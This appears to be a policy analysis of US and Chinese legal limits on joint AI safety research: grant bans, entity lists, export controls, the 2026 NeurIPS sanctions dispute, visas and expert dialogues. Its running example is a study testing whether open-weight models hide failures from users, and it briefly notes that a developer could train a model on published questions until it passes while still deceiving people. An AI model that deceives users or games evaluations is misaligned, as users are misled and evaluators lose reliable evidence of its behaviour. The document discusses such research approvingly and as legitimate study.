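Suppose an American computer science professor and a doctoral student at Shanghai Jiao Tong University want to test whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, deceive their users. They give a model a task it can't complete and a reason to hide its failure. Then they ask the model what it did and compare its answer with the record of its actions. They plan to publish the prompts, the code and the results.

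The professor does not need an export licence to write this paper. Shanghai Jiao Tong's Section 1286 listing doesn't restrict exports, and even an Entity List entry would not stop the two from sharing research they intend to publish. The models are already public, and American ones are common in Chinese laboratories. WIRED found that Meta's open-weight Llama models appeared in 106 Chinese papers at the 2025 conference.

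If an American company lent the professor an unreleased model or told her in confidence how it had trained one, she might need a licence before passing either to Shanghai. She would also have to check the chip rules before sending the student an advanced AI processor.

On 4 December 2026, a researcher could still use a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for joint work with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, because the agency's ban was still a draft. She would have to disclose any support she received from the university, and the NSF could ask her to change the project if it thought the collaboration was risky.

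If the ban takes effect as drafted, she could no longer use the grant for this work. She might argue that the NSF letter covers restricted entities and their employees, and that a doctoral student on a scholarship may be neither. But the student's supervisor is an employee, the paper would carry the name of the student's university, and the experiments might run on its computers. Few American universities would sign a certification that depended on this argument.

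US and Chinese researchers might instead work separately and publish together. Phoenix (凤凰网) reported that universities have asked the NSF whether a shared byline on independent work would count as collaboration. Kevin Wozniak of COGR said that co-authorship isn't necessarily collaboration, although NIH treats it as one sign of collaboration.

The safer option is for the professor to publish the test alone. The student can then download it, find its faults and publish an improved version, which the professor can use in turn. It is hard to see how the NSF could call that a collaboration if the two never made any arrangement. But each exchange might take months instead of an afternoon, and neither would learn what the other had tried and abandoned.

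The researcher can't use a Defense Department grant for the joint paper unless the department grants a waiver in the national interest. She could argue that Americans need to know whether Chinese models deceive them and that a Chinese speaker would design better tests. The law doesn't guarantee her a waiver, however good her argument, and the basic ban applies even though the test has no obvious military use.

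The department may discover a violation long after it has paid for the work. According to AAU, the defence law for fiscal year 2025 requires the department to examine research awards periodically. An earlier law requires it to notify anyone it suspects of knowingly engaging with a listed institution and to let them appeal.

If a foundation pays for the whole project, neither ban prevents the paper. But the Defense Department has warned universities that any research collaboration with a listed institution could "negatively impact their eligibility" for future federal funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*. A university could therefore worry even about a privately funded paper.

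Summaries of the defence law add to that worry. AAU writes that the law prohibits funding for universities "that conduct fundamental research in collaboration with" listed entities, which could mean that one privately funded paper makes the whole university ineligible. The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears* describes a narrower ban on spending defence funds on research that involves such collaboration. The narrower reading is more plausible. If a single outside project disqualified a university, the department would probably say so, but it warns only that such projects might affect eligibility.

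Universities may discourage collaborations before a court settles the legal question. After Shanghai Jiao Tong's listing, the University of Illinois told its researchers to exercise "extreme caution" over formal and informal collaborations. The professor's university may object to her privately funded paper even if the law permits it.

**A partner at an unlisted university.** If the student were instead in Tsinghua University's computer science department, the professor could use any of the three funding sources for the same test, because USC's *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List* (2026), a copy of the July edition, doesn't include Tsinghua as a whole. Both federal agencies might still review the risk.

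| Who pays | Student at Shanghai Jiao Tong | Student at Tsinghua |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Allowed for now, with disclosure; forbidden under the draft ban | Allowed, with disclosure |
| Defense Department | Forbidden without a waiver | Allowed if the project passes a risk review |
| Private foundation | Allowed, though the American university may object | Allowed |

The answers in the last column depend on the student's exact position. The Section 1286 list includes Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, so the defence ban would apply again if a co-author also worked there. In May 2026 the centre published *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), an essay in which Xiao describes AI safety as one of the few areas where meaningful cooperation is still possible. An American could read and cite the essay but could not use a defence grant to develop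 its ideas with the centre.

The White House budget office's draft rule would remove most of the difference between the two universities, because it covers China as a country. Phoenix gives the example of Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate in chemistry whom Tsinghua recently recruited from Berkeley. Under the rule, an American scientist could not use federal money to work with him without an exception. Critics quoted in China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) warned of "near-complete decoupling". That overstates the effect on AI research, because companies and private donors fund a lot of it.

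### Who the grant bans don't bind

An American AI company that takes no federal money can run the deception test with Shanghai Jiao Tong's computer scientists, as long as it obeys export controls and sanctions. So can a non-profit safety institute that relies on donations, or a university in Canada without an American grant. But Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) notes that the NSF intends its policy to cover contracts as well as grants, so a company with an NSF research contract could be bound by it too.

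US companies have long done AI research in China. Microsoft founded a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Bucknall and colleagues use the laboratory as their main example of industrial cooperation. No grant condition would have stopped that work, but the laboratory also trained people who later built Chinese competitors. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a Chinese developer of open models.

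A researcher can't always avoid the bans by moving a project from her university to a private institute. Many safety researchers have posts at both. The NSF's draft ban on accepting support from a listed university would still apply to a grant holder's work at the institute, and free use of Shanghai Jiao Tong's computers might count as support.

This division of duties fits the security risk poorly, because the grant bans fall mainly on researchers whose work is easiest to share safely. A professor who tests public models and publishes everything has few secrets to leak. The valuable secrets, such as unreleased models and the methods for training them, are mostly inside companies that the bans don't reach. Those companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their secrets, and export controls cover some of them.

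### Two listed partners: the Beijing Academy and Zhipu

Work on AI safety does not protect a Chinese institution from being put on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In March 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops AI models, helped host a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together senior Chinese and Western scientists. The department added the academy to the list a year later.

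The department said it was listing the academy and 11 other organisations, including six units of the server maker Inspur, because they developed advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for Chinese customers with close ties to the military-industrial complex. It published no evidence about the academy's projects.

Chen reported in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* that the academy called the listing a "mistake" and asked Washington to revoke it. The academy argued that the listing had "seriously undermined open cooperation in global AI". It described itself as a non-governmental, non-profit body that shared its results with the world, and said it had released about 200 open models, which users had downloaded nearly 600 million times.

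The academy's answer doesn't really address the accusation, because an institute can publish most of its models and still do other work for military customers. "Non-governmental" overstates the academy's independence, since China's science ministry and Beijing's city government backed its founding. But the department gave the academy very little to rebut, so outsiders can't tell whether the department had found a weapons project or was mainly worried about what the army could do with the academy's models.

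Americans can still write publishable papers on AI safety with the academy's staff, and the department that listed the academy has never required a licence for such papers. Equipment for a joint laboratory could need one, however. The NSF's draft ban would stop its grants from funding the papers.

In May 2024 Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that develops large language models, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments organised around a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to assess severe risks from their models and publish frameworks for managing them. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several subsidiaries to the Entity List, saying that their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

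A company can sign a safety commitment and also sell to an army, so the two decisions don't contradict each other. But the listing makes it harder for companies to carry out the commitments together. An American company doesn't need a licence to compare published safety frameworks with Zhipu. Before its engineers explain an unpublished safeguard in detail, though, they must check whether the explanation contains controlled technology. A cautious company lawyer will probably tell them to keep to published material.

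### Which safety topics rivals could share

Researchers can use the lists to identify risky partners, but not risky safety topics. Bucknall and colleagues try to fill this gap by asking whether each kind of joint work could advance the most capable AI systems, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other technologies or infrastructure, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

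| Area | Example | Main dangers | Bucknall's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware; a partner hides a way to cheat | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country bends standards to suit its own industry | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or computers for safety experiments | Misuse of the computers; tampering | More challenging |
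| Evaluations | Measuring how well a model can plan a cyberattack | Techniques that draw out hidden abilities; sensitive knowledge | More challenging |

Verification suits joint research because it mostly confirms a claim that someone has already made. A method for proving how many chips a training run used doesn't help anyone build a better model. Designing the method may still expose sensitive information, since devices that monitor chips can require detailed knowledge of the hardware, and an inspector inside a data centre may notice how its owners protect it. A partner could also build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

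Protocols are written procedures for tasks such as reporting accidents or deciding when a model is too risky to release. They mostly record what both sides already know, so they contain little to leak. Even a standard for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, can describe general defences without revealing any company's own. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often use international standards to favour their own products.

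Shared infrastructure is harder because it has many uses. A computing cluster that two countries build for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model. Software is usually less sensitive, and Bucknall and colleagues say rivals could probably share tools such as Inspect, the British government's open toolkit for testing models.

Evaluations can also leak capabilities, though less obviously. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to get it to perform as well as it can, and anyone can then use the same technique to get better results from the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A weapons programme can also measure its progress with a good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen. Testing for false or biased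 answers carries much less risk.

The deception test is an evaluation, but a fairly safe one. It uses public models, requires no knowledge of weapons, and produces a set of questions, a kind of joint product that Bucknall and colleagues consider low-risk. The main danger is that a developer could train a model on the questions until it passed while still deceiving people in other situations, but publishing the questions creates that danger even if every author is American.

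The four-part analysis is careful, but it relies on judgement rather than measurement. It does not estimate how likely any leak is or weigh the benefits of cooperation. Two of the 22 authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists and so has a stake in cooperation. None of the 22 lists a Chinese institution, so the paper can't show which topics Chinese officials would be willing to share.

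### The military objection

Safety research can also make weapons better. An army has good reason to keep an AI system out of its drones if the system misreads orders or behaves unpredictably. Researchers who fix those faults make the drones more useful to any army, including China's. Bucknall and colleagues partly accept this when they warn that safety advances can make a system more suitable for deployment. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and that also made models perform better.

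Supporters of cooperation can reply that Americans are safer if a rival's most dangerous weapons don't go off by mistake. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that both governments still see some shared interest of this kind.

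The nuclear example is a much stronger argument for sharing some safety methods than others. A lock on a warhead makes an accident less likely without making a deliberate attack more effective, and a method for verifying an arms agreement has a similar advantage. Making a drone follow commands more reliably also makes it more effective in a deliberate attack. American officials could reasonably welcome work on the first kind of method and refuse to help with the second.

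The military objection is also partly an objection to publishing. Chinese army researchers can read the deception paper no matter who wrote it, so a ban on co-authorship withholds only what the American would have taught the student in conversation. Such know-how probably matters less than usual when all of a test's prompts and code are public, though the student might still learn which ideas failed and how his co-author chooses new ones.

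A rule based on institutions can't make these distinctions. The Defense Department's ban would stop a grant holder from working with Shanghai Jiao Tong to define an "AI incident", which is one of the safest joint projects on Bucknall's list. The ban wouldn't stop the same researcher from working with an unlisted university on new ways to draw dangerous abilities out of a model. A reviewer might notice the second project, but officials who rely only on lists of institutions will block some harmless safety work and miss some of the most worrying work.

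### China's own limits

The student in Shanghai also has to follow Chinese law. China has restricted exports of some AI techniques since 2020, when it added personalised recommendation technology to its control list. Rules from 2018 require government-funded scientists to give their data to their institution before submitting it to a foreign journal. Data that the authorities classify as "important" needs a security assessment before it can leave the country. A test made of invented questions should raise few of these problems, but one built from real users' conversations could raise several.

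On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). The controls would apply to running a restricted model on servers abroad, but would not apply to foreigners using it through a website or app. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

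The draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The professor could therefore download a published Chinese model and test it without Beijing's permission. She could also use the student's methods once he had published them.

The rules are less clear before publication. The professor can send the student her unfinished code because she intends to publish it, but the Chinese exemption, as AsiaOne describes it, covers only what is already public. If the student's code contained one of the 23 technologies, sending a draft to America might count as an export even though the published version would be exempt. Until China adopts a final list, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A simple set of test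 questions probably would not count as a listed technology, but a student who wants to share an unreleased Chinese model, or the tools for controlling a team of AI agents, should ask his university first.

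## Effects on conferences, visits and expert dialogues on AI

Most AI researchers meet their foreign colleagues at conferences. NeurIPS is among the largest, and Chinese laboratories are among its main contributors. The Californian non-profit foundation that runs it must obey American sanctions even when the conference takes place abroad. In March 2026 the foundation misjudged what those sanctions required, and for four days it appeared to have shut out some of China's biggest technology companies.

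### The NeurIPS ban and its reversal

On Monday 23 March the foundation published its handbook for authors. In a new clause, it explained that American law forbids providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people who represent sanctioned institutions, and concluded that "we are unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions", according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the original text. The clause linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury's sanctions office.

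The tool searches several lists. The SDN list names people and organisations that Americans may not deal with. Another list covers companies that the Treasury links to the Chinese military, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, but that list only stops Americans from trading in those companies' securities. An engineer who typed "Huawei" into the tool would have found a match and reasonably assumed that NeurIPS would reject her paper.

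News reports differed widely on how many institutions the clause excluded. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, cited about 873 Chinese entities, but that is the figure for the SDN list, whose members NeurIPS was already turning away. The Wire China counted "dozens" of Chinese entities in the wider database, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, and understood the ban to cover their collaborators too. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) named Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology as sanctioned. Both are on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which the Treasury's tool does not search. But the clause also referred to "trade restrictions", so their researchers had some reason to worry.

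On Wednesday 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional society, urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that two Tencent researchers had declined senior roles. On Thursday the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, also protested, announcing that day that she would not referee any papers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

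On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. It also said that papers accepted there would no longer count as research output for its funding programmes, as Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported. Later that day NeurIPS reversed the policy and apologised. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers that led it to link to a tool covering far more restrictions than it had to enforce. It would exclude only those on the US Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, and the Reuters reporter Baptista confirmed that this had been the conference's earlier practice.

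CAST kept its boycott in place after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair, a senior reviewing role, told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" at home. National scientific bodies had also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. But in late November the boycotted conference's organising committee still included members from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

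### What the law required

NeurIPS never had to exclude Huawei, because a ban on trading a company's shares does not restrict reviewing its papers. It is less clear whether NeurIPS has to refuse papers from people on the SDN list. NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, describes peer review for them as "strictly prohibited" and extends the ban to anyone affiliated with them. The policy also places OFAC in the State Department when it is part of the Treasury, which gives some reason to doubt the legal advice.

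A 1988 amendment by Howard Berman, a California Democrat, exempts "information or informational materials" from American sanctions. In a dispute with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American society that publishes nearly 100 journals, the Treasury considered how the exemption applies to scientific papers. IEEE had tried to pay for a conference venue in Tehran and learned that this would be illegal. It then asked the Treasury what else it was doing wrong, according to Physics Today's *US Government Backs Off From Imposing Restrictions on Publishers* (2004).

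In autumn 2003 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) replied that correcting the grammar of an Iranian manuscript, or reordering its sentences, might be a prohibited service. Representative Howard Berman called this position "patently absurd". During the dispute, IEEE kept sending papers from embargoed countries to reviewers but did not edit them, and in one year it printed about 30 Iranian papers exactly as submitted. Other publishers, including the American Institute of Physics, refused to comply with OFAC's position.

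On 2 April 2004 OFAC conceded that the Berman Amendment covers peer review and copy-editing. It still opposed joint research and co-authored papers with scientists in embargoed countries, according to IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling* (2004). That December it issued a general licence for Cuba, Sudan and Iran that allowed Americans to collaborate on publications and make substantive edits to them, according to Mondaq's *The Information Divide*.

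The 2004 ruling suggests that NeurIPS may still be excluding more people than the law requires. A senior OFAC official told Physics Today that it applied to other publishers in a similar position. But the ruling concerned authors who lived in embargoed countries, not people the Treasury had blocked by name, and no court has decided whether reviewing a blocked person's paper is a service. A cautious lawyer could defend NeurIPS's current policy, but not the one it published in March.

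### Why organisations exclude too many people

IEEE made a similar mistake over China in 2019. On 16 May the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, and on 22 May IEEE (2019) issued a statement on what employees of those companies could still do. An e-mail telling IEEE journal editors not to use Huawei employees as peer reviewers soon spread on Chinese social media, according to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*. Huawei's staff could still submit papers and attend conferences. The China Computer Federation said it would suspend all dealings with IEEE.

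The ban ended on 2 June, after American officials told IEEE that export controls did not apply to its publishing. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) explained that the society had acted quickly to protect its volunteers and members from legal risk and "significant penalties".

Bans on people from listed Chinese institutions are usually broader than the law requires, because an organisation that is unsure exactly what the law allows has a good reason to exclude people. IEEE may have to pay a heavy fine if it wrongly lets a Huawei engineer review a paper, but if it wrongly excludes him, he suffers most of the harm and the journal finds another reviewer. Universities have the same incentive to discourage professors from writing lawful papers with listed partners.

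Asking the government first is sensible, and in 2019 it worked within days, but it can backfire. IEEE's earlier questions about Iran led to a ruling that made ordinary editing look illegal, while publishers that had never asked carried on as before.

How quickly an organization reverses an exclusion seems to depend partly on how much disruption the excluded people can cause. The Iranian dispute lasted more than two years, and most of IEEE's roughly 1,800 members in Iran gave up their membership. IEEE reversed the Huawei ban in 11 days, and NeurIPS reversed its own ban in four. By then China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and the conference needed more than 20,000 reviewers a year. A small workshop that turned away one author from Harbin would face no such pressure, and probably nobody outside would hear of it.

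The 2026 correction is also less secure than the one in 2019, when Commerce had told IEEE what the export rules meant. NeurIPS changed its own reading of the sanctions without any public ruling from the Treasury, so its lawyers could change their minds again.

### Visas and travel

The main US restriction on Chinese researchers entering the country is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed on 29 May 2020 and President Biden kept. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have ties to an organisation that supports military-civil fusion. Undergraduates and permanent residents are exempt, as are people in fields that officials think would not help the Chinese military.

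The government has not published the list of universities it uses to apply the proclamation. Applicants have tried to reconstruct it from visa refusals, which suggest that it includes the Seven Sons of National Defence and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, a major computing school. A student may therefore learn that her university is on the list only after an American laboratory has offered her a place.

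The proclamation also covers past ties, unlike most of the grant rules. Suppose a researcher earned her first degree at Beihang and now works at Tsinghua. An American professor could write a paper with her on an NSF grant even under the agency's draft ban, because Tsinghua as a whole is not listed. But consular officials might refuse her a visa to spend a year in his laboratory because of her Beihang degree. She could still apply for a short business visa to attend a conference, since the proclamation doesn't cover those, though officials can refuse it on other grounds.

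In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. He did not define either group. In August President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. By then the State Department had revoked about 6,000 student visas in 2025. That total covers all nationalities, and the department mostly cited overstays and crimes, so the figure is poor evidence of how many Chinese scientists lost visas over their research.

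Uncertainty about visas may matter more than the number of revocations. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that he now finds it very hard to get any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Visa policy may be one reason, but those students also have good alternatives in China and elsewhere.

Americans who want to visit China mostly face reporting requirements, such as those in the trip-reporting systems that the White House wants large research universities to run. Some states go further. In November 2024 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred state employees, including professors at public universities, from travelling to China for work. Even where a trip is allowed, people may not want it on their record. Ren Mengye of New York University, who was communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that colleagues worry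 about whether to give talks at Chinese universities at all.

China has reportedly discouraged travel too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of concern that the travelers might reveal secrets. In March 2026 Reuters mentioned reports that China had stopped two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving while regulators reviewed its sale to Meta. The Manus case concerned an acquisition, so it is weak evidence about how China treats ordinary scientists. But if China keeps its best AI researchers at home, easier American visas would not bring them to American conferences.

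Conference organisers can avoid some of these problems by meeting outside the United States. NeurIPS holds its 2026 conference in Sydney from 6 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris, so a Chinese author can present a paper without an American visa. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born physicist in London, told The Transmitter that he would be happy to see conferences leave the United States if that made them more inclusive. However, the foundation that runs NeurIPS is American, so it will remain subject to American sanctions law unless it moves too.

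### Expert dialogues

Expert dialogues are smaller than conferences and closer to diplomacy. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose participants sign joint statements on the most serious risks from AI, met in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Participants have included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and the Canada-based scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons.

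US research-security rules restrict very little of what happens during a meeting. The grant bans do not stop an American scientist from arguing with a professor from a listed university about whether AI systems might escape human control. Most legal problems come from what the scientist brings, who pays for the meeting and what the participants do afterwards.

| What an American scientist might do | Position on 4 December 2026 |
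|---|---|
| Discuss published research with someone from a listed university | Lawful |
| Describe a company's confidential training method | May need an export licence |
| Pay the hotel bill of someone on the SDN list | Forbidden without a Treasury licence |
| Accept an honorary post at a listed host while holding an NSF grant | Allowed if disclosed; forbidden under the NSF's draft |
| Write a joint paper afterwards on a Defense Department grant | Forbidden without a waiver if the partner is on the Section 1286 list |

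The privacy of these meetings makes the export rules slightly harder to apply. The rules exclude information that speakers release at a conference open to the interested public, but this exclusion doesn't cover invitation-only dialogues. Results that a scientist intends to publish remain outside the rules either way. However, an engineer from an AI company who explains an unpublished safeguard at one of these dialogues can't rely on the conference exclusion.

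Sanctions law has become somewhat clearer about conferences with sanctioned speakers. In 2022 OFAC refused to let an American non-profit, the Foundation for Global Political Exchange, include such speakers at a conference in Beirut, on the grounds that giving them an audience was a service. The foundation sued, and OFAC dropped its objection in a settlement in November 2024. According to Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024), OFAC relied on four facts: the foundation would not make financial transactions with the speakers, give them anything of value such as lodging, act on their behalf, or arrange any specialised training or assistance to or from them.

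The last condition could be awkward for AI scientists, because a session on how to test a model for dangerous abilities is much harder to distinguish from technical assistance than a political speech in Beirut is. Morgan Lewis advises Americans not to exchange technical information with sanctioned people at all. Few Chinese AI scientists are likely to be affected, because the Treasury has mostly left China's universities off the SDN list.

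The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped host the 2024 meeting, is now on the Entity List. An American researcher could still attend a meeting there, but if the academy paid for her flight, the NSF's draft ban on research support from listed organisations might apply. A plane ticket to a discussion is probably hospitality rather than research support, but the NSF has not distinguished between the two, so a university lawyer may prefer that she pay for it herself.

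Brookings, a Washington think tank, has held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019 with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which is now on the Section 1286 list. The listing forbids defence-funded research with the centre, but not these talks.

There are few documented cases of people staying away from such dialogues because of American research rules. The researchers named as withdrawing in 2026 withdrew from NeurIPS, and they did so to protest the rules rather than to comply with them. The accounts of Americans avoiding China are mostly anonymous or second-hand. The number could be higher, because invitation-only meetings publish the names of people who signed a statement but not of those who declined an invitation. The Commerce Department's listing of the Beijing Academy did not end the series, since the Shanghai meeting went ahead four months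 later. However, that meeting took place before scientists faced the NSF's draft ban or the listing of Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong.

### The official dialogue

The US and Chinese governments also discuss AI directly. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The two sides held the first session in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the November meeting, said who would staff the channel or defined what counted as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,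 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

These talks need people who understand the technology. The two countries held an earlier AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing, because both governments sent generalist diplomats and security officials instead of people from institutions that could test advanced models or had authority over them. Staffing may not be the main reason, since a new administration often drops its predecessor's projects. But diplomats without technical advisers would still struggle to agree on when a misbehaving model should trigger a warning to the other side.

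The American delegation can still include experts in testing AI models, because the grant bans apply to universities and researchers who take federal research money, not to government officials carrying out diplomacy. The government's largest group of model testers works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024. Either could send experts to the talks.

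The Wolf Amendment, an older rule, could hinder bilateral talks with China. It binds OSTP, the White House science office, as well as NASA, and Asia Society names OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, as a possible participant. To take part, his office would probably have to use the amendment's exception for activities it certifies as safe, or dispute the amendment's constitutionality, as the Justice Department did in 2011. OSTP does not face this restriction at multilateral meetings. One of its advisers spoke at an international dialogue on AI governance in summer 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

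Disorder within the US government is a bigger obstacle to expert dialogue than any research rule. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations temporarily. An executive order that month set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and American experts can't share the thresholds from those tests with China. Asia Society finds a similar problem in Beijing, where no agency is clearly responsible for evaluating the most advanced models.

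The research rules matter more for the work between official meetings. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Academics could prepare much of this material, such as a shared scale for incident severity, but the funding bans limit which Chinese partners they can work with on federal grants.

Former American officials argue that renewed AI talks with China would show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). American scientists who have worked with Chinese laboratories could help officials interpret what they hear. If fewer American scientists visit China or publish with Chinese colleagues, future delegations will have fewer people with that experience to ask.

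## Which rules Congress voted for and which officials made

Congress, presidents of both parties and many agencies have made the rules about which Chinese scientists an American may work with. A rule has full democratic authorisation if elected legislators voted for the rule itself. Its authorisation is weaker if they voted only to let officials make rules of that kind, and weaker still if officials relied on a general power that Congress granted for other purposes.

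### How policy moves away from a law

Legislators can't settle every detail of a policy, so they leave some to agencies. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained why legislators may be unable to correct what an agency does. Suppose strictness towards Chinese partners runs from 0 (no restrictions) to 10 (no contact). The House wants 4, the Senate 5 and the president 8, and they agree on a law meant to produce 5, but the agency applies it at 7.

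Both houses want to return to 5, but the president prefers 7 and can veto the correction, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds majority in each house. The agency can safely choose anything between 4 and 8, because any move within that range leaves the House, the Senate or the president worse off. All three would agree to overrule it only if it went beyond 8. Political scientists use the term "bureaucratic drift" for this movement away from what the enacting legislators wanted.

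McCubbins, Noll and Weingast concluded that punishing an agency after it acts controls it only weakly. Legislators therefore try to constrain it in advance with deadlines, public comment and reporting requirements, which warn affected groups before the policy is settled.

To show that officials drifted from a law, one has to know what the legislators who passed it wanted. A rule that contradicts the statute would be strong evidence of drift, and so would a rule that officials adopted after Congress had voted it down. A rule that covers far more people than the statute requires is weaker evidence. If the statute commands the rule, or a later Congress extended it after seeing how officials applied it, that is evidence against drift. Inaction by Congress is little evidence either way, because Congress leaves most agency rules alone, including some that most members dislike.

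### What the votes approved

Most of the laws behind the research-security rules passed easily.

| Law | What it did for research security | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDAA for fiscal 2019 | Section 1286; the current export-control statute | 359–54 | 87–10 |
| NDAA for fiscal 2020 | White House working group on research security | 377–48 | 86–8 |
| NDAA for fiscal 2021 | Disclosure of funding; Section 1260H | 322–87 | 81–13 |
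| CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | Training, certificates, reports on foreign money | 243–187 | 64–33 |
| NDAA for fiscal 2025 | Ban on defence-funded work with Section 1286 institutions | 281–140 | 85–14 |
| NDAA for fiscal 2026 | Extension of that ban | 312–112 | 77–20 |

Members were also voting on many issues unrelated to Chinese co-authors. The fiscal 2021 figures come from the votes that overrode President Trump's veto, which he had issued over military base names and the liability of internet companies. The main purpose of the CHIPS Act was to give the semiconductor industry about $52 billion. In 2024 many House Democrats opposed the defence bill because it restricted medical treatment for transgender children of service members.

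The yearly defence bill is "must-pass" legislation (Agarwal, *House Passes FY26 NDAA*, 2025), so members often accept sections they dislike or have never read. They also have little time to debate amendments. When the House took up its fiscal 2027 bill, it adopted hundreds of amendments in five packages, each by voice vote after at most 40 minutes of debate, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's floor guide, *H.R. 8800*. The second package held 54 amendments, which left at most about 44 seconds for each. The House also adopted a separate amendment to keep certain foreign nationals out of non-public areas of the national laboratories, again by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted.

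The large majorities are therefore weak evidence that members supported any one rule. But Congress has addressed research security in nearly every defence law since 2018, under both Democratic and Republican majorities. It probably would not have done so if many members had objected.

### The legal authority for each rule

Congress can undo a rule most easily through a spending law, because a veto would risk a government shutdown. Otherwise, it usually has to pass a separate law and get the president to sign it.

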